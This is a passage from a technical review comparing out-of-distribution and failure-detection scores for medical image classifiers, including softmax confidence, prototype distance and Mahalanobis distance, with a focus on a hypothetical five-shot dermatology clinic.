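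The comparison covered 16 scores, 12 computed from the network's output layer and four from its inner layers. Most of the output-layer scores did about as well as softmax confidence. On skin images with ResNet18, for example, maximum logit, energy and an average over several networks all had AUROCs between 48% and 50% for OOD detection. DICE, which keeps only the most influential connections to the output layer, reached 68.5% there and also had the best failure detection, at 67.8%. But Anthony and Kamnitsas chose DICE's settings using OOD images, so they present its results as an upper bound.

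The inner-layer scores were less uniform. GRAM, for example, scored 53.6% for rulers with ResNet18 and 72.3% with VGG16. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance, detected ultrasound annotations with an AUROC of 52.7% on VGG16, almost the same as softmax confidence. A score based on distances inside the network can therefore still miss the artefact.

### Why a ruler can raise confidence

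To see how the artefacts affected the diagnoses, Anthony and Kamnitsas made an artefact-free copy of each of the 478 images. They outlined the artefact by hand, filled the area with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They decided against a generative model because it might have added a new artefact or changed the true diagnosis. If the classifier's answer differs between the original and the copy, the artefact is the likely cause. Some diagnoses were correct only with the artefact, and others only without it.

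An unfamiliar object such as a ruler can raise the classifier's confidence if its marks resemble a pattern that the network associates with one diagnosis, because they can raise the logit for that diagnosis. Suppose a lesion without a ruler has logits of 1.0 for "mole" and 0.5 for "other", which gives a softmax confidence of 0.62. If the ruler adds 2 to the first logit, confidence rises to 0.92. If it adds 2 to the second instead, the diagnosis changes to "other" with a confidence of 0.82.

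Mahalanobis distance does not depend on which diagnosis the ruler favours. Anthony and Kamnitsas computed it on an early layer, where the network represents simple features such as lines and edges. A ruler produces unusual values there, however the later layers process them. This also makes the distance a poor guide to errors, because a ruler beside an easily recognised mole makes the image unusual without making it hard to diagnose.

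The paired copies also show a weakness in failure detection as a measure. It credits a score for giving high confidence to a correct diagnosis, even when the diagnosis is correct only because of the ruler. The classifier could lose that accuracy in a clinic where rulers appear beside different lesions.

### Applying both filters

Anthony and Kamnitsas then used the scores to reject cases with VGG16. Softmax confidence alone made the remaining diagnoses more accurate but hardly reduced the proportion of images with artefacts. Of the images with artefacts that it accepted, a larger share than before rejection were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact. Mahalanobis distance alone removed more of the images with artefacts, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than with no rejection, even on familiar images. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance first and softmax confidence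 second gave more accurate diagnoses and left fewer images with artefacts, but rejected more cases.

The paper is ambiguous about how many familiar cases the two filters removed. It sets each threshold at "the 75 percentile" of the scores of familiar test images and removes every prediction below it. Taken literally, each filter would keep only 25% of familiar cases. If the filters acted independently, about 6% would pass both, or roughly nine of the 140 skin images. If the threshold was instead meant to accept 75% of familiar cases, as FPR95 accepts 95%, about 56% would pass both, and a clinic would still have to review the other 44%. The second reading is more plausible, since an accuracy based on nine images would mean little.

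The trial also lacks a comparison at equal coverage. Two filters reject more cases than one, and a stricter softmax threshold alone would probably raise accuracy too. But the result shows that the filters remove different images, which is a reason to consider using both.

### Other scanners, tumours and operations

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 scores on a wider range of shifts than rulers alone, using 14 datasets grouped into three benchmarks. The first benchmark's classifier sorts cells in tissue images into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. The second recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates normal brain MRI scans from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. They measured only OOD detection, so their results don't directly show how well the scores catch wrong diagnoses.

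Their closest equivalent to prototype distance is SHE, a score they describe as the distance from an image's embedding to the average embedding of its class. The averages come only from training images that the classifier labelled correctly. The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, on selected test sets for SHE, softmax confidence and two versions of Mahalanobis distance, one using the last hidden layer and the other combining all layers.

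| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Distance to class average (SHE) | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: same tumour type, other scanners | 53.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 99.2 |
| Tissue: new tumour type, same scanner | 60.2 | 63.0 | 63.7 | 71.5 |
| Tissue: another new tumour type, same scanner | 53.7 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 73.8 |
| Surgery: robotic operations on pigs | 34.6 | 33.5 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
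| Brain: same diagnoses, another scanner | 54.5 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| Brain: stroke | 63.3 | 85.0 | 94.7 | 98.5 |

Gutbrod and colleagues rank the scores by their results on near-OOD images, which resemble the training images but show something different. Averaged over the three benchmarks, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 53.2%, SHE 67.7% and last-layer Mahalanobis distance 78.6%. SHE's lead over softmax confidence comes almost entirely from the brain scans, where it was 37 points ahead. It was 6 points ahead on tissue images, and both scores had an AUROC of about 50% on surgical images.

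Distance to a class average can fail when confidence does, as happened with the pig operations. The classifier labelled many of the unfamiliar robotic instruments as "grasper", with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% for familiar images given that label. Their embeddings lay close to those of real graspers, so SHE also ranked them as familiar. Mahalanobis distance still detected them, probably because it gives more weight to directions in which the training embeddings hardly vary. A score called Residual, which uses only those directions, reached 95.5% on the same images.

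Gutbrod and colleagues also report FPR95, but their figures seem to count a different error from the one defined earlier. In the tissue benchmark, the values for single datasets are whole-number shares of the 251 familiar test images (84.06%, for example, is 211 of 251), so they must be the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On near-OOD images, the average was 92% for softmax confidence, 67% for SHE and 51% for last-layer Mahalanobis distance. With any of the three scores, a clinic that wanted to catch 95% of near-OOD images would have to review at least half of its familiar images.

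Some AUROCs fell far below 50%, meaning the score ranked the OOD images as more familiar than the ID images. For surgical frames with moderate smoke, the AUROC was 24% for softmax confidence, 26% for SHE and 38% for last-layer Mahalanobis distance. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the classifier responds mainly to the instrument and little to smoke elsewhere in the frame, which could explain an AUROC near 50% but not values this far below it.

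How the videos were divided may explain the rest. The familiar test frames all come from one operation that supplied no training images. The smoky frames come from five operations, four of which did supply training images. The smoky frames may therefore score as more familiar because they share patients and lighting with the training images.

### A new disease from the same source

On brain scans, last-layer Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.7% for stroke, a new disease, but the stroke scans also came from different places than the training scans. The AUROC was nearly as high, at 92.6%, for scans that had the original diagnoses but came from a scanner left out of training. The score may have recognised where a scan was made rather than what disease it showed, so these results aren't strong evidence that distance detects new diseases.

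In the tissue benchmark, two new tumour types came from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the training images. On these tumours, softmax confidence, SHE and last-layer Mahalanobis distance all had AUROCs between 51% and 64%, and none was consistently best. This is an imperfect test of new-class shift because the classifier sorts cells rather than tumours, so it could correctly recognise a dividing cell in a tumour type it had never seen.

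Older studies of chest X-rays match the clinic's problem more closely. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on ten lung conditions and held out four other findings, including enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs. No score, including softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, detected the held-out findings significantly better than chance across all repeated trials. Many of the same methods adequately detected unrelated pictures and X-rays taken from the wrong angle.

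A year later, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, held out some of the diseases in another chest X-ray collection. With a classifier trained on enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs, softmax confidence detected fractures with an AUROC of 67.8%, compared with 58.0% for Mahalanobis distance. In a second test, the known classes were lung opacity and fluid around the lung, and the new ones were fractures and pneumonia. Softmax confidence then had an AUROC of 45.8% and Mahalanobis distance 52.6%. The embeddings of known and new diseases overlapped heavily, and Berger and colleagues suggest that Gaussian distributions fitted the embeddings poorly.

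ODIN was the best score in both tests, at 84.1% and 86.2%. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, then computes softmax confidence on the altered image. It did worse on the wider benchmark, where Gutbrod and colleagues measured a near-OOD average of 54.2%.

The two papers also disagree about whether Mahalanobis distance works better on medical images or everyday photographs. Berger and colleagues found it excellent at telling photographs of house numbers from those of animals and vehicles (98.4%, against 93.9% for softmax confidence) but poor on X-rays. Gutbrod and colleagues found that it worked well on medical images and poorly on photographs. With a classifier trained on a thousand classes, last-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 55.4% on near-OOD photographs, against 76.0% for softmax confidence. They suggest that distances may be more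 useful on medical images because these vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make their embeddings more compact.

That explanation does not fit the X-rays, which had only two known classes per test. Where the unfamiliar images came from is a better explanation. House numbers differ from animals in colour, texture and framing, whereas an X-ray of a fracture may differ from other X-rays in the same collection only in the fracture. The number of classes could still matter for the thousand-class result, so the source of the images may not explain the whole disagreement.

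### Which layer measures the distance

The performance of distance scores also depends on which layer their features come from. Anthony and Kamnitsas used an early layer because earlier work had found rulers easiest to detect there. When only the scanner changed in the tissue benchmark, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 58.6% using the last layer and 99.2% using all layers combined. Early layers contain the colours and textures that distinguish scanners, but training a network to recognise cells does little to preserve them through to the last layer.

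For the new tumour types on the original scanner, the all-layer version reached only 71.5% and 73.8%. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its success depends heavily on differences in image acquisition, and they warn that its near-perfect average may mislead. The version also learned how to weight the layers from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, taken from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, and a clinic might not have such examples.

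A standard prototypical classifier measures distance in its final embedding, so the weak last-layer results are more relevant to it. Adding a second distance on an early layer could detect images that come from a new scanner or contain a ruler, but it would also flag many images that the classifier can classify correctly. Anthony and Kamnitsas also report that Mahalanobis distance predicted errors poorly at every layer they used.

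### More evidence on wrong predictions

Tests on everyday photographs also support softmax confidence for failure detection. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on datasets with 10 to 200 classes. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer (a newer design) pretrained on a large image collection. Many scores differed too little to name a winner, so they used statistical tests to identify the group tied for best in each setting.

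Scores based on class probabilities, including softmax confidence, made up most of the best group for separating right from wrong predictions on familiar images with both networks. For OOD detection, the best group changed with the network, the number of classes and the size of the shift. On the convolutional network, maximum logit and energy did well on small shifts, and scores based on prototypes or decision boundaries did well on large ones. One prototype score, class-typical matching, was often among the best there but contributed less on the transformer. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that adapting a large pretrained network to a new task changes how its prototypes are arranged.

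Their OOD test compares unfamiliar images only with familiar images that the classifier got right. This prevents a score from being rewarded or penalized for flagging familiar images that the classifier got wrong, but it also removes many of the ambiguous cases a clinic would see. The resulting AUROCs are therefore not directly comparable with those from tests that include such cases.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also summarise two earlier studies of failure detection. In *A call to reflect on evaluation practices for failure detection in image classification* (2022), Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax confidence beat more elaborate scores under most shifts, but OOD methods did better on new-class images that also differed from the training images in other ways. In *Understanding silent failures in medical image classification* (2023), Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger tested scores on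 skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images and CT scans of lung nodules, and found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence. The advanced scores named in the summary rely on special training or repeated predictions, so the second study supports softmax confidence as a baseline but does not compare it with distance-based scores.

### Which scores need more than a few images

All the medical classifiers described here were trained on far more images than a 5-shot classifier. The smallest class in the surgery benchmark had 93 training frames. Five images per class are enough to compute softmax confidence and the distance to a class average, although the average will be rough. Mahalanobis distance needs many more images, and the number depends on the layer and on whether the classes share a covariance matrix.

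Anthony and Kamnitsas used a separate covariance matrix for each class. The first stage of a ResNet18 has 64 channels, so inverting these matrices at that stage would require at least 65 images of every disease, and estimating them well would require many more.

Sharing one covariance matrix between classes helps, but last-layer embeddings can still have more dimensions than there are training images. Gutbrod and colleagues trained their tissue classifier on roughly 1,900 images, while the final embedding of its ResNet50 network has 2,048 dimensions. Even this comparatively large training set was probably too small to measure variance in every direction.

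Residual has a similar problem. The 25 support images leave many directions unmeasured, and Residual would count any deviation in those directions as a sign that an image is OOD, but new photographs of the clinic's own five diseases would deviate there too. The all-layer Mahalanobis score needs labelled OOD images as well as familiar ones, and DICE's reported results also depended on tuning with OOD images. All of these comparisons estimated the covariance matrix from the classifier's own training images, so none tested one estimated from a larger public collection.

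## Which score works better with only a few labelled images per disease?

In tests on everyday photographs with one or five labelled images per class, distance to the support images detects new classes better than softmax confidence does. It is unknown whether this holds for medical images, as a short search found no study that compares prototype distance with softmax confidence in one few-shot medical classifier at a fixed number of shots. The indirect medical evidence comes mainly from vision-language models, where a softmax score beat the corresponding distance score in six of nine tests. These studies measure accuracy and OOD detection, so they do not show which score is better at failure detection.

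### Everyday photographs with one and five shots

Outside medicine, this problem is called few-shot open-set recognition. The classifier has to sort images into classes it knows from a few examples and also detect images of other classes. *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* (Boudiaf, Bennequin et al., 2023) compares 20 methods on this problem. Each test draws ten classes that the network did not see in training. Five serve as the known classes, with one or five labelled images each, and the other five supply the unfamiliar images. The classifier receives 15 new images from each of the ten classes. All the images come from the same collection, so this is a new-class shift without a domain shift.

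SimpleShot assigns each image to the class with the nearest average and uses softmax confidence as its OOD score. Another method measures the distance from an image to its nearest neighbours in the support set. The table gives both methods' OOD detection AUROCs, in per cent, on two sets of photographs.

| Photographs and shots | Softmax confidence (SimpleShot) | Distance to nearest support images |
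|---|---|---|
| *mini*ImageNet, 1 shot | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| *mini*ImageNet, 5 shots | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| *tiered*ImageNet, 1 shot | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| *tiered*ImageNet, 5 shots | 77.4 | 80.2 |

Distance did better in every row, by 3 to 6 points. With one shot, the distance to the nearest support image is the same as the prototype distance, because each prototype is a single image. With five shots the two differ, so the five-shot results are for a score that is only similar to prototype distance.

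The same benchmark includes FEAT, which adjusts the prototypes to each new task, and SnaTCHer (Jeong, Choi and Kim, 2021), which uses the same classifier but adds a score for how far an image diverges from the set of prototypes. Their accuracies are identical, but on *mini*ImageNet FEAT's softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 52.5% with one shot and 53.3% with five, whereas SnaTCHer's score reached 70.1% and 76.6%. FEAT's probabilities may have been so extreme that almost every image scored close to 1, in which case a higher temperature might have reduced the difference.

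Boudiaf and colleagues' own method, OSLO, also relies on distance. It gives each new image a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how familiar the image looks:

$$\xi(x)=\sigma\Big(a-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_k z_k D_k\Big)$$

Here *D<sub>k</sub>* is the squared distance to the prototype of class *k*, *z<sub>k</sub>* is the current probability of that class, and *a* and λ are constants. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one class has nearly all the probability, the sum nearly equals the squared distance to that class's prototype, so the weight ranks images by prototype distance.

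OSLO then recomputes each prototype from the support images and the new images, counting each new image according to its weight, and repeats the two steps. On *mini*ImageNet with one shot, the AUROC was 71.8% after the first step and 74.9% at the end. In a version that ignored the weights, the prototypes moved towards the unfamiliar images and the AUROC fell to 65.0%. Five other methods that learn from the whole batch of new images mostly raised accuracy, but they assume that every image belongs to a known class. Their AUROCs on *mini*ImageNet were between 50% and 67%.

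OSLO would help little in a clinic that diagnoses patients one at a time, because its advantage depends on having many new images at once. With one new image per known class, it did about as well as a simple baseline that uses SimpleShot for the diagnosis and nearest-neighbour distance for the OOD score. In one-shot tests that included birds, aircraft and fungi, that baseline did better on average than all the specialised open-set methods that handle one image at a time. The networks in those tests had learned from general photographs, much as a clinic would use a network trained on something other than its own diseases.

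### Why Mahalanobis distance does worse

*HyperMix* (Mehta, Liang and colleagues, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that many newer OOD scores fail to beat softmax confidence when labelled images are few. But the distance it tested was Mahalanobis distance, with a mean and a covariance matrix for each class, and its new classes came from the same collection of photographs as the known ones.

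Softmax confidence outperformed Mahalanobis distance on a prototypical network with five classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs. Its AUROC was 75.4% against 66.2% with five shots, and 75.6% against 68.0% with ten. The difference was similar on *mini*ImageNet with five shots (72.7% against 61.0%), although that test used a hypernetwork, a network that generates a classifier's weights from the support images.

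Mehta and colleagues attribute the result to a degenerate covariance matrix, and a comparison of the matrices from few-shot and many-shot settings supported this. The clinic's 25 images have the same problem, because five embeddings of one class vary in at most four independent directions, while the network's final embedding has 640 dimensions. Going from five to ten images per class adds only five directions, which fits the small improvement.

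The two papers' findings are compatible, because Mehta and colleagues did not test plain prototype distance or nearest-neighbour distance, neither of which requires a covariance matrix.

Mehta and colleagues also measured the effect of mislabelled support images, which matters in medicine because a clinic's five melanoma images may include one that is not melanoma. They replaced some support images with images of other classes without changing the labels. On CIFAR-100, with the hypernetwork, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 79.9% with a tenth of the support images mislabelled to 77.4% with a fifth and 63.9% with two fifths. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 63.5% to 54.8% over the same range. They did not test plain prototype distance, but a mislabelled image would affect it too, since each image makes up a fifth of a five-shot average.

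### Training a network to expect unlisted classes

Several few-shot methods train the network to indicate when an image belongs to none of the known classes. *Few Shot Open Set Recognition Using Meta Learning* (2020) introduced one called PEELER. It includes images from randomly chosen extra classes in each training episode and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images.

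In Boudiaf and colleagues' benchmark on *mini*ImageNet, SimpleShot's softmax confidence had an AUROC of 65.0% with one shot and 70.6% with five, compared with 60.6% and 67.4% for PEELER. Boudiaf and colleagues copied PEELER's figures from the original paper instead of rerunning it, so some of the gap may come from other differences in the setup.

HyperMix similarly takes its unfamiliar images from the training classes left out of each five-class episode, so it needs no extra dataset. It blends some of these images with images of the known classes and trains the network to be less confident about the blends. It also blends support images with one another. With five shots on CIFAR-100, HyperMix raised the AUROC of the hypernetwork's softmax confidence from 78.4% to 82.4%. A developer could train on public skin images in the same way, leaving some diseases out of each episode, before the clinic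 adds its own 25 images.

Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, call an image out-of-support if it comes from the same source as the support images but belongs to none of their classes. They use "OOD detection" to mean finding images from an entirely different source. In their example, the support images show pugs and Newfoundlands, so an image of a Labrador is out-of-support. The Merkel cell carcinoma photographed with the clinic's own dermatoscope is also out-of-support, only because it isn't one of the five diseases the clinic listed.

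One of their methods, background detection, adds an imaginary extra class at a fixed distance from every image. In the earlier example, the two prototypes were at (0, 0) and (2, 0). If the extra class is at a distance of 5 and the distances are not squared, its probability is 0.006 for a query at (0, 0) and 0.988 for the remote query at (0, 10). Ordinary softmax on squared distances gave both queries the same confidence. The extra class stays at 5 when the other distances grow, so the added distance no longer cancels in the softmax.

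Kvinge and colleagues' main method, GROOS, replaces the fixed distance with the distance to a fixed point, usually the origin, which represents the data in general rather than any one class. The program flags an image that lies much closer to this point than to any prototype. They compared both methods with plain prototype distance, using five classes and five labelled images per class. The table gives the AUROCs as percentages.

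| Images | Prototype distance | Background detection | GROOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 88.6 | 86.9 | 90.2 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 89.2 | 88.0 | 90.6 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.5 |

Prototype distance scored within 2 points of GROOS on all three sets and slightly above background detection. The comparison does not include softmax confidence, but Kvinge and colleagues cite an earlier study in which softmax confidence on a prototypical network performed poorly on out-of-support images. The AUROCs on CIFAR-100 are much higher than Mehta and colleagues' 75%, probably in part because this network had already been trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. The 13-point gap therefore does not measure the advantage of using distance.

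These networks had also trained on other classes from the same dataset before the test. Kvinge and colleagues trained few-shot models on one dataset, tested them on very different ones, and concluded that the models were still far from satisfactory. A clinic faces this harder task if it uses a network trained on photographs of animals and furniture.

Newer methods keep an explicit alternative to the known classes. *Task-adaptive negative envision for few-shot open-set recognition* (2022) uses each task's support set to generate a "negative" prototype for unfamiliar images. It reached 79.9% on *mini*ImageNet with five shots, about 4 points above nearest-neighbour distance. *Learning Unknowns from Unknowns* (2024) generates several negative prototypes. *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (2021) combines the two scores by feeding the class probabilities and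 a set of distances, along with a third input, to a small network that learns to recognise unfamiliar images. Such a network could learn to flag both remote and ambiguous cases, but it has to learn from examples how much weight to give each input.

### Medical vision-language models without tuning

A direct medical test would be fairly easy to design by adapting *Beyond the Simplex* (2026), which trains each network once, freezes its embeddings and applies 11 scores to them, including the distance to the nearest prototype and several scores based on logits. Two of its five datasets are medical. One has four known and four unknown types of blood cell, and the other has six known and three unknown types of colon tissue. Repeating the experiment with five support images per class would compare the scores under the clinic's conditions.

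The nearest existing medical comparison is a zero-shot test of maximum logit against MCM by Ju, Zhou and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*. MCM is softmax confidence. Maximum logit stands in for prototype distance, but uses a text embedding instead of a class average.

The experiments covered eye photographs, chest X-rays and lung tissue, and used a model for each field that recognised its diseases well. Each model had two known classes: one disease, and either normal or benign. The three groups of unfamiliar images were new diseases, known classes in a different kind of image, and everyday photographs. The table gives AUROCs for OOD detection as percentages.

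| Field and model | Unfamiliar images | Maximum logit | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye (FLAIR) | Macular degeneration and glaucoma | 40.3 | 53.9 |
| Eye (FLAIR) | Known classes, ultra-wide-field camera | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| Eye (FLAIR) | Everyday photographs | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Chest X-ray (UniMedCLIP) | COVID-19 pneumonia | 44.0 | 53.7 |
| Chest X-ray (UniMedCLIP) | Known classes, CT scans | 62.5 | 75.9 |
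| Chest X-ray (UniMedCLIP) | Everyday photographs | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| Lung tissue (QuiltNet) | Squamous cell carcinoma | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Lung tissue (QuiltNet) | Known classes, colon tissue | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| Lung tissue (QuiltNet) | Everyday photographs | 83.2 | 51.9 |

MCM scored higher than maximum logit in six of the nine rows, though by less than 3 points in two of them. On new diseases, it won by 14 points on eye photographs and 10 on X-rays, and lost by 5 on lung tissue. But its AUROC on new diseases was never above 56%, so it was at best slightly better than chance. Maximum logit's AUROC fell below 50% for two of the three groups of new diseases, which means those models matched the new diseases to the descriptions more closely than they matched the known ones.

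The results for everyday photographs fit the formulas. With two classes, MCM depends only on the gap between the two similarities. An everyday photograph may resemble neither description of lung tissue and still have as large a gap as a real tissue image. Maximum logit would then detect it but MCM would not, as happened with QuiltNet. With UniMedCLIP, the photographs seem to have matched the X-ray descriptions about as well as the X-rays did, so maximum logit could not separate them.

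Some of the images of known classes also differ in ways that a clinic would hardly call a domain shift. An ultra-wide-field photograph of the eye does come from another device, but a CT scan is a different examination from an X-ray, and the colon is a different organ from the lung. The last two are contextual shifts in Hong and colleagues' terms, so the CT and colon rows provide little evidence about a melanoma photographed with a phone.

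It is uncertain how far the comparison carries over to prototypes made from images. Training on captions determines where a description lies in the space it shares with images, and an image can be close to it for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as the type of examination. An average of five real melanoma images may be a better reference point. Changing only the wording of the descriptions made a large difference. When Ju and colleagues replaced the simple descriptions for FLAIR with sets that mention typical lesions and other clinical details, MCM's AUROC on ultra-wide-field photographs rose from 42.4% to 87.7%. With one such set, UniMedCLIP's AUROC on everyday photographs fell from 62.9% to 13.3%, and they observed that some models put nearly all everyday photographs into one class with high confidence.

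### After tuning with 8 to 50 images per disease

Ju and colleagues also tuned the models with 50 labelled images per class. MCM's average AUROC across the three groups of new diseases rose from 54.5% to 71.3% after tuning with CoOp, which adjusts the text prompts. This gain of 17 points is much larger than the average difference of 6 points between MCM and maximum logit before tuning. Ju and colleagues used only MCM with the tuned models, so the results do not show whether tuning would have helped maximum logit more.

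Using more than ten labelled images per disease made little difference. Ju and colleagues tested this using FLAIR with LoCoOp, an extension of CoOp designed for OOD detection. The table gives the AUROCs in per cent.

| Unfamiliar images | 10 shots | 20 shots | 30 shots | 40 shots | 50 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New eye diseases | 73.5 | 74.2 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Known classes, ultra-wide-field camera | 61.9 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
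| Everyday photographs | 84.1 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 88.3 |

Ju and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained model, which already produces useful embeddings before it sees any of these images. Prompt tuning also changes few parameters, so extra images can alter the model only slightly. The curve starts at ten shots, twice the clinic's five, and covers one model and two classes. In the everyday-photograph tests, going from one shot to five improved the results of both softmax confidence and nearest-neighbour distance by 5 to 8 points, so the steepest part of the curve may lie below ten shots.

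In *Global and Local Vision-Language Alignment for Few-Shot Learning and Few-Shot OOD Detection*, Yan, Guan and colleagues used fewer images, 8 or 16 per disease, and left out 1, 2 and 4 as too extreme. They tested on three benchmarks. Skin40 has 40 known skin diseases and takes its unfamiliar images from 158 others in the same collection. RFMiD6 has six known and six unknown eye conditions. ISIC8 has eight skin diseases photographed with a dermatoscope, but its unfamiliar images come from a separate collection, DermNet, so a detector could succeed by recognising where an image came from.

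Their method, GLAli, starts from CLIP, a general vision-language model, and is designed to keep the background of an image from influencing the result. A lesion may fill only a small part of the frame, and an embedding of the whole image mixes the lesion with healthy skin, hair and clothing. CLIP's image network also cuts the image into small squares, 196 at the resolution used here, and produces an embedding for each. During training, GLAli compares each square's embedding with the average embedding of several descriptions of the disease. It treats the 50 most similar squares as lesion and the 50 least similar as background.

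Training then pulls lesion squares of the same disease together and pushes those of different diseases apart. All the background squares go into one extra class, which provides unfamiliar examples without requiring additional images. A new patient's image has no disease label to compare the squares with, so the program uses all the squares and gives more weight to those that resemble the whole image. The weighted similarities produce one number per disease, and MCM converts these numbers into the OOD score.

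On Skin40 with 16 shots, GLAli classified 68.6% of known cases correctly and had an AUROC of 71.1% for OOD detection. Its FPR95 was 78.3%, so it would accept about 16 of 20 patients with unlisted diseases, compared with 19 for guessing. GLAli did better than all six methods that Yan and colleagues compared it with, on all three benchmarks and at both 8 and 16 shots, so the other methods would have accepted even more of these patients.

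Yan and colleagues used the MCM score throughout, but AUROC rose by 7.4 percentage points as they added other components to their method. The plain version had an AUROC of 63.7%. Descriptions from a language model raised it to 64.2%, and adjusting their embeddings to match the training images raised it to 67.2%. Training on lesion and background squares raised it to 67.5%, and using the squares in the final comparison raised it to 71.1%. Yan and colleagues did not try a distance score on the finished embeddings, although any score that works on a trained classifier would fit their method.

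### When a few unfamiliar examples are available

"Few-shot" can also mean that there are few unfamiliar images but many familiar ones. In *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 2,343 cross-sectional retinal scans to tell normal eyes from three forms of age-related macular degeneration. The smallest class had 312 scans. They then measured how well various scores detected three other retinal diseases and photographs of the back of the eye, a different type of image.

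Araújo and colleagues compared three scores before the classifier had seen any unfamiliar examples: softmax confidence, cosine distance to the nearest class centre (prototype distance, but with plentiful data) and Mahalanobis distance. On the new diseases, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 69.1%, cosine distance 85.1% and Mahalanobis distance 65.6%. On the photographs, the figures were 61.3%, 99.4% and 89.4%, in the same order. They think the embedding keeps information that is lost in the conversion to class probabilities, and that Mahalanobis distance did worse than cosine distance because the embeddings did not follow Gaussian distributions.

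The distance score led by 16 points on new diseases in the retinal scans, but it had no consistent advantage in the chest X-ray and tissue tests, which had plentiful data. The diseases may be easier to separate on retinal scans. However, the scans also came from several clinical trials and two makes of scanner. If some trials enrolled patients with only one disease, the distance score could partly reflect which trial a scan came from.

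Araújo and colleagues then added a few scans of the new diseases to the training set and gave them an extra output class, called a reject bucket. The table shows the AUROCs for new diseases, in per cent, by number of examples per disease.

| Examples per new disease | Probability of the reject bucket | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| 4 | 93.5 | 91.1 |
| 8 | 96.4 | 93.7 |

Cosine distance worked better with one example per disease, but the reject bucket worked better with four or more. However, the reject bucket did not generalise to the eye photographs, where its AUROC with four examples per disease was 67.1%, against 99.2% for cosine distance. The choice of examples also mattered. Two of the new diseases cause fluid to build up in the retina, as one of the known forms of macular degeneration does. Examples of the third disease, which does not cause this, did little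 to help detect the other two. A dermatology clinic could collect a few images of unlisted skin cancers as examples, but the detector might still miss a cancer that looks different from them.

A clinic can also collect unfamiliar cases while it uses the classifier. *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, introduces CSO, a method that learns from such cases without labels. CSO starts with thousands of familiar images and a score that combines Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the two nearest training images. After each batch of new patients, it marks images scoring above a threshold as unfamiliar and retrains. The updated score is the distance from the familiar images minus a multiple of the distance from the suspected unfamiliar ones. The multiple is small while there are few suspected cases, and CSO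 gradually shifts to an ordinary two-class network as their number grows.

In one test, CSO learned from 4,261 healthy chest X-rays and then received ten batches of 50 images, a fifth of which showed disease. Its FPR95, averaged over time, was 34.9%, compared with 53.8% for a Mahalanobis detector that did not update. It also had the lowest FPR95 on finger X-rays, where the unfamiliar images showed other bones. On retinal photographs, it did better than the fixed detector but worse than three of the other updating methods.

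The scaling matters because, without it, a few unfamiliar examples can make a detector worse. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, a Mahalanobis detector without unfamiliar examples had an AUROC of 86.0%. Subtracting the distance to five unfamiliar examples without scaling lowered the AUROC to 84.7%, while using ten examples raised it to 89.9%. CSO's scaled version reached 91.8% with five.

Wrong labels are another risk. Suppose a batch contains 40 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images, and the detector flags 5% of the familiar ones and half of the unfamiliar ones. It then learns from seven images it has labelled unfamiliar, two of them wrongly. If the clinic sends flagged cases to a dermatologist anyway, the dermatologist's diagnoses can replace these labels. CSO would still need changes for a 5-shot classifier, because it estimates its first covariance matrix from thousands of familiar images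 and the clinic has 25.

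## What happens when some diseases have far fewer images than others?

When a classifier has many images of some diseases and few of others, both softmax confidence and prototype distance tend to flag cases of the rare diseases as unfamiliar. Softmax confidence does this because the classifier learns during training how common each disease is, and prototype distance does it because an average of a few images is a poor estimate of the true class centre. In a recent comparison on three medical datasets, scores based on the classifier's outputs beat Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin, but the network had also learned from outlier images, which favours those scores. On new diseases, the best method did only moderately better than chance.

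Suppose the dermatology clinic now has 100 images of common moles but still only five of dermatofibroma. Researchers call a collection like this long-tailed because a few common (head) classes have most of the images and many rare (tail) classes have very few.

### What softmax confidence learns from disease frequency

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each disease given the image. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how well the image fits the disease and on how common the disease was in training:

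$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k\,p(x\mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p(x\mid j)}$$

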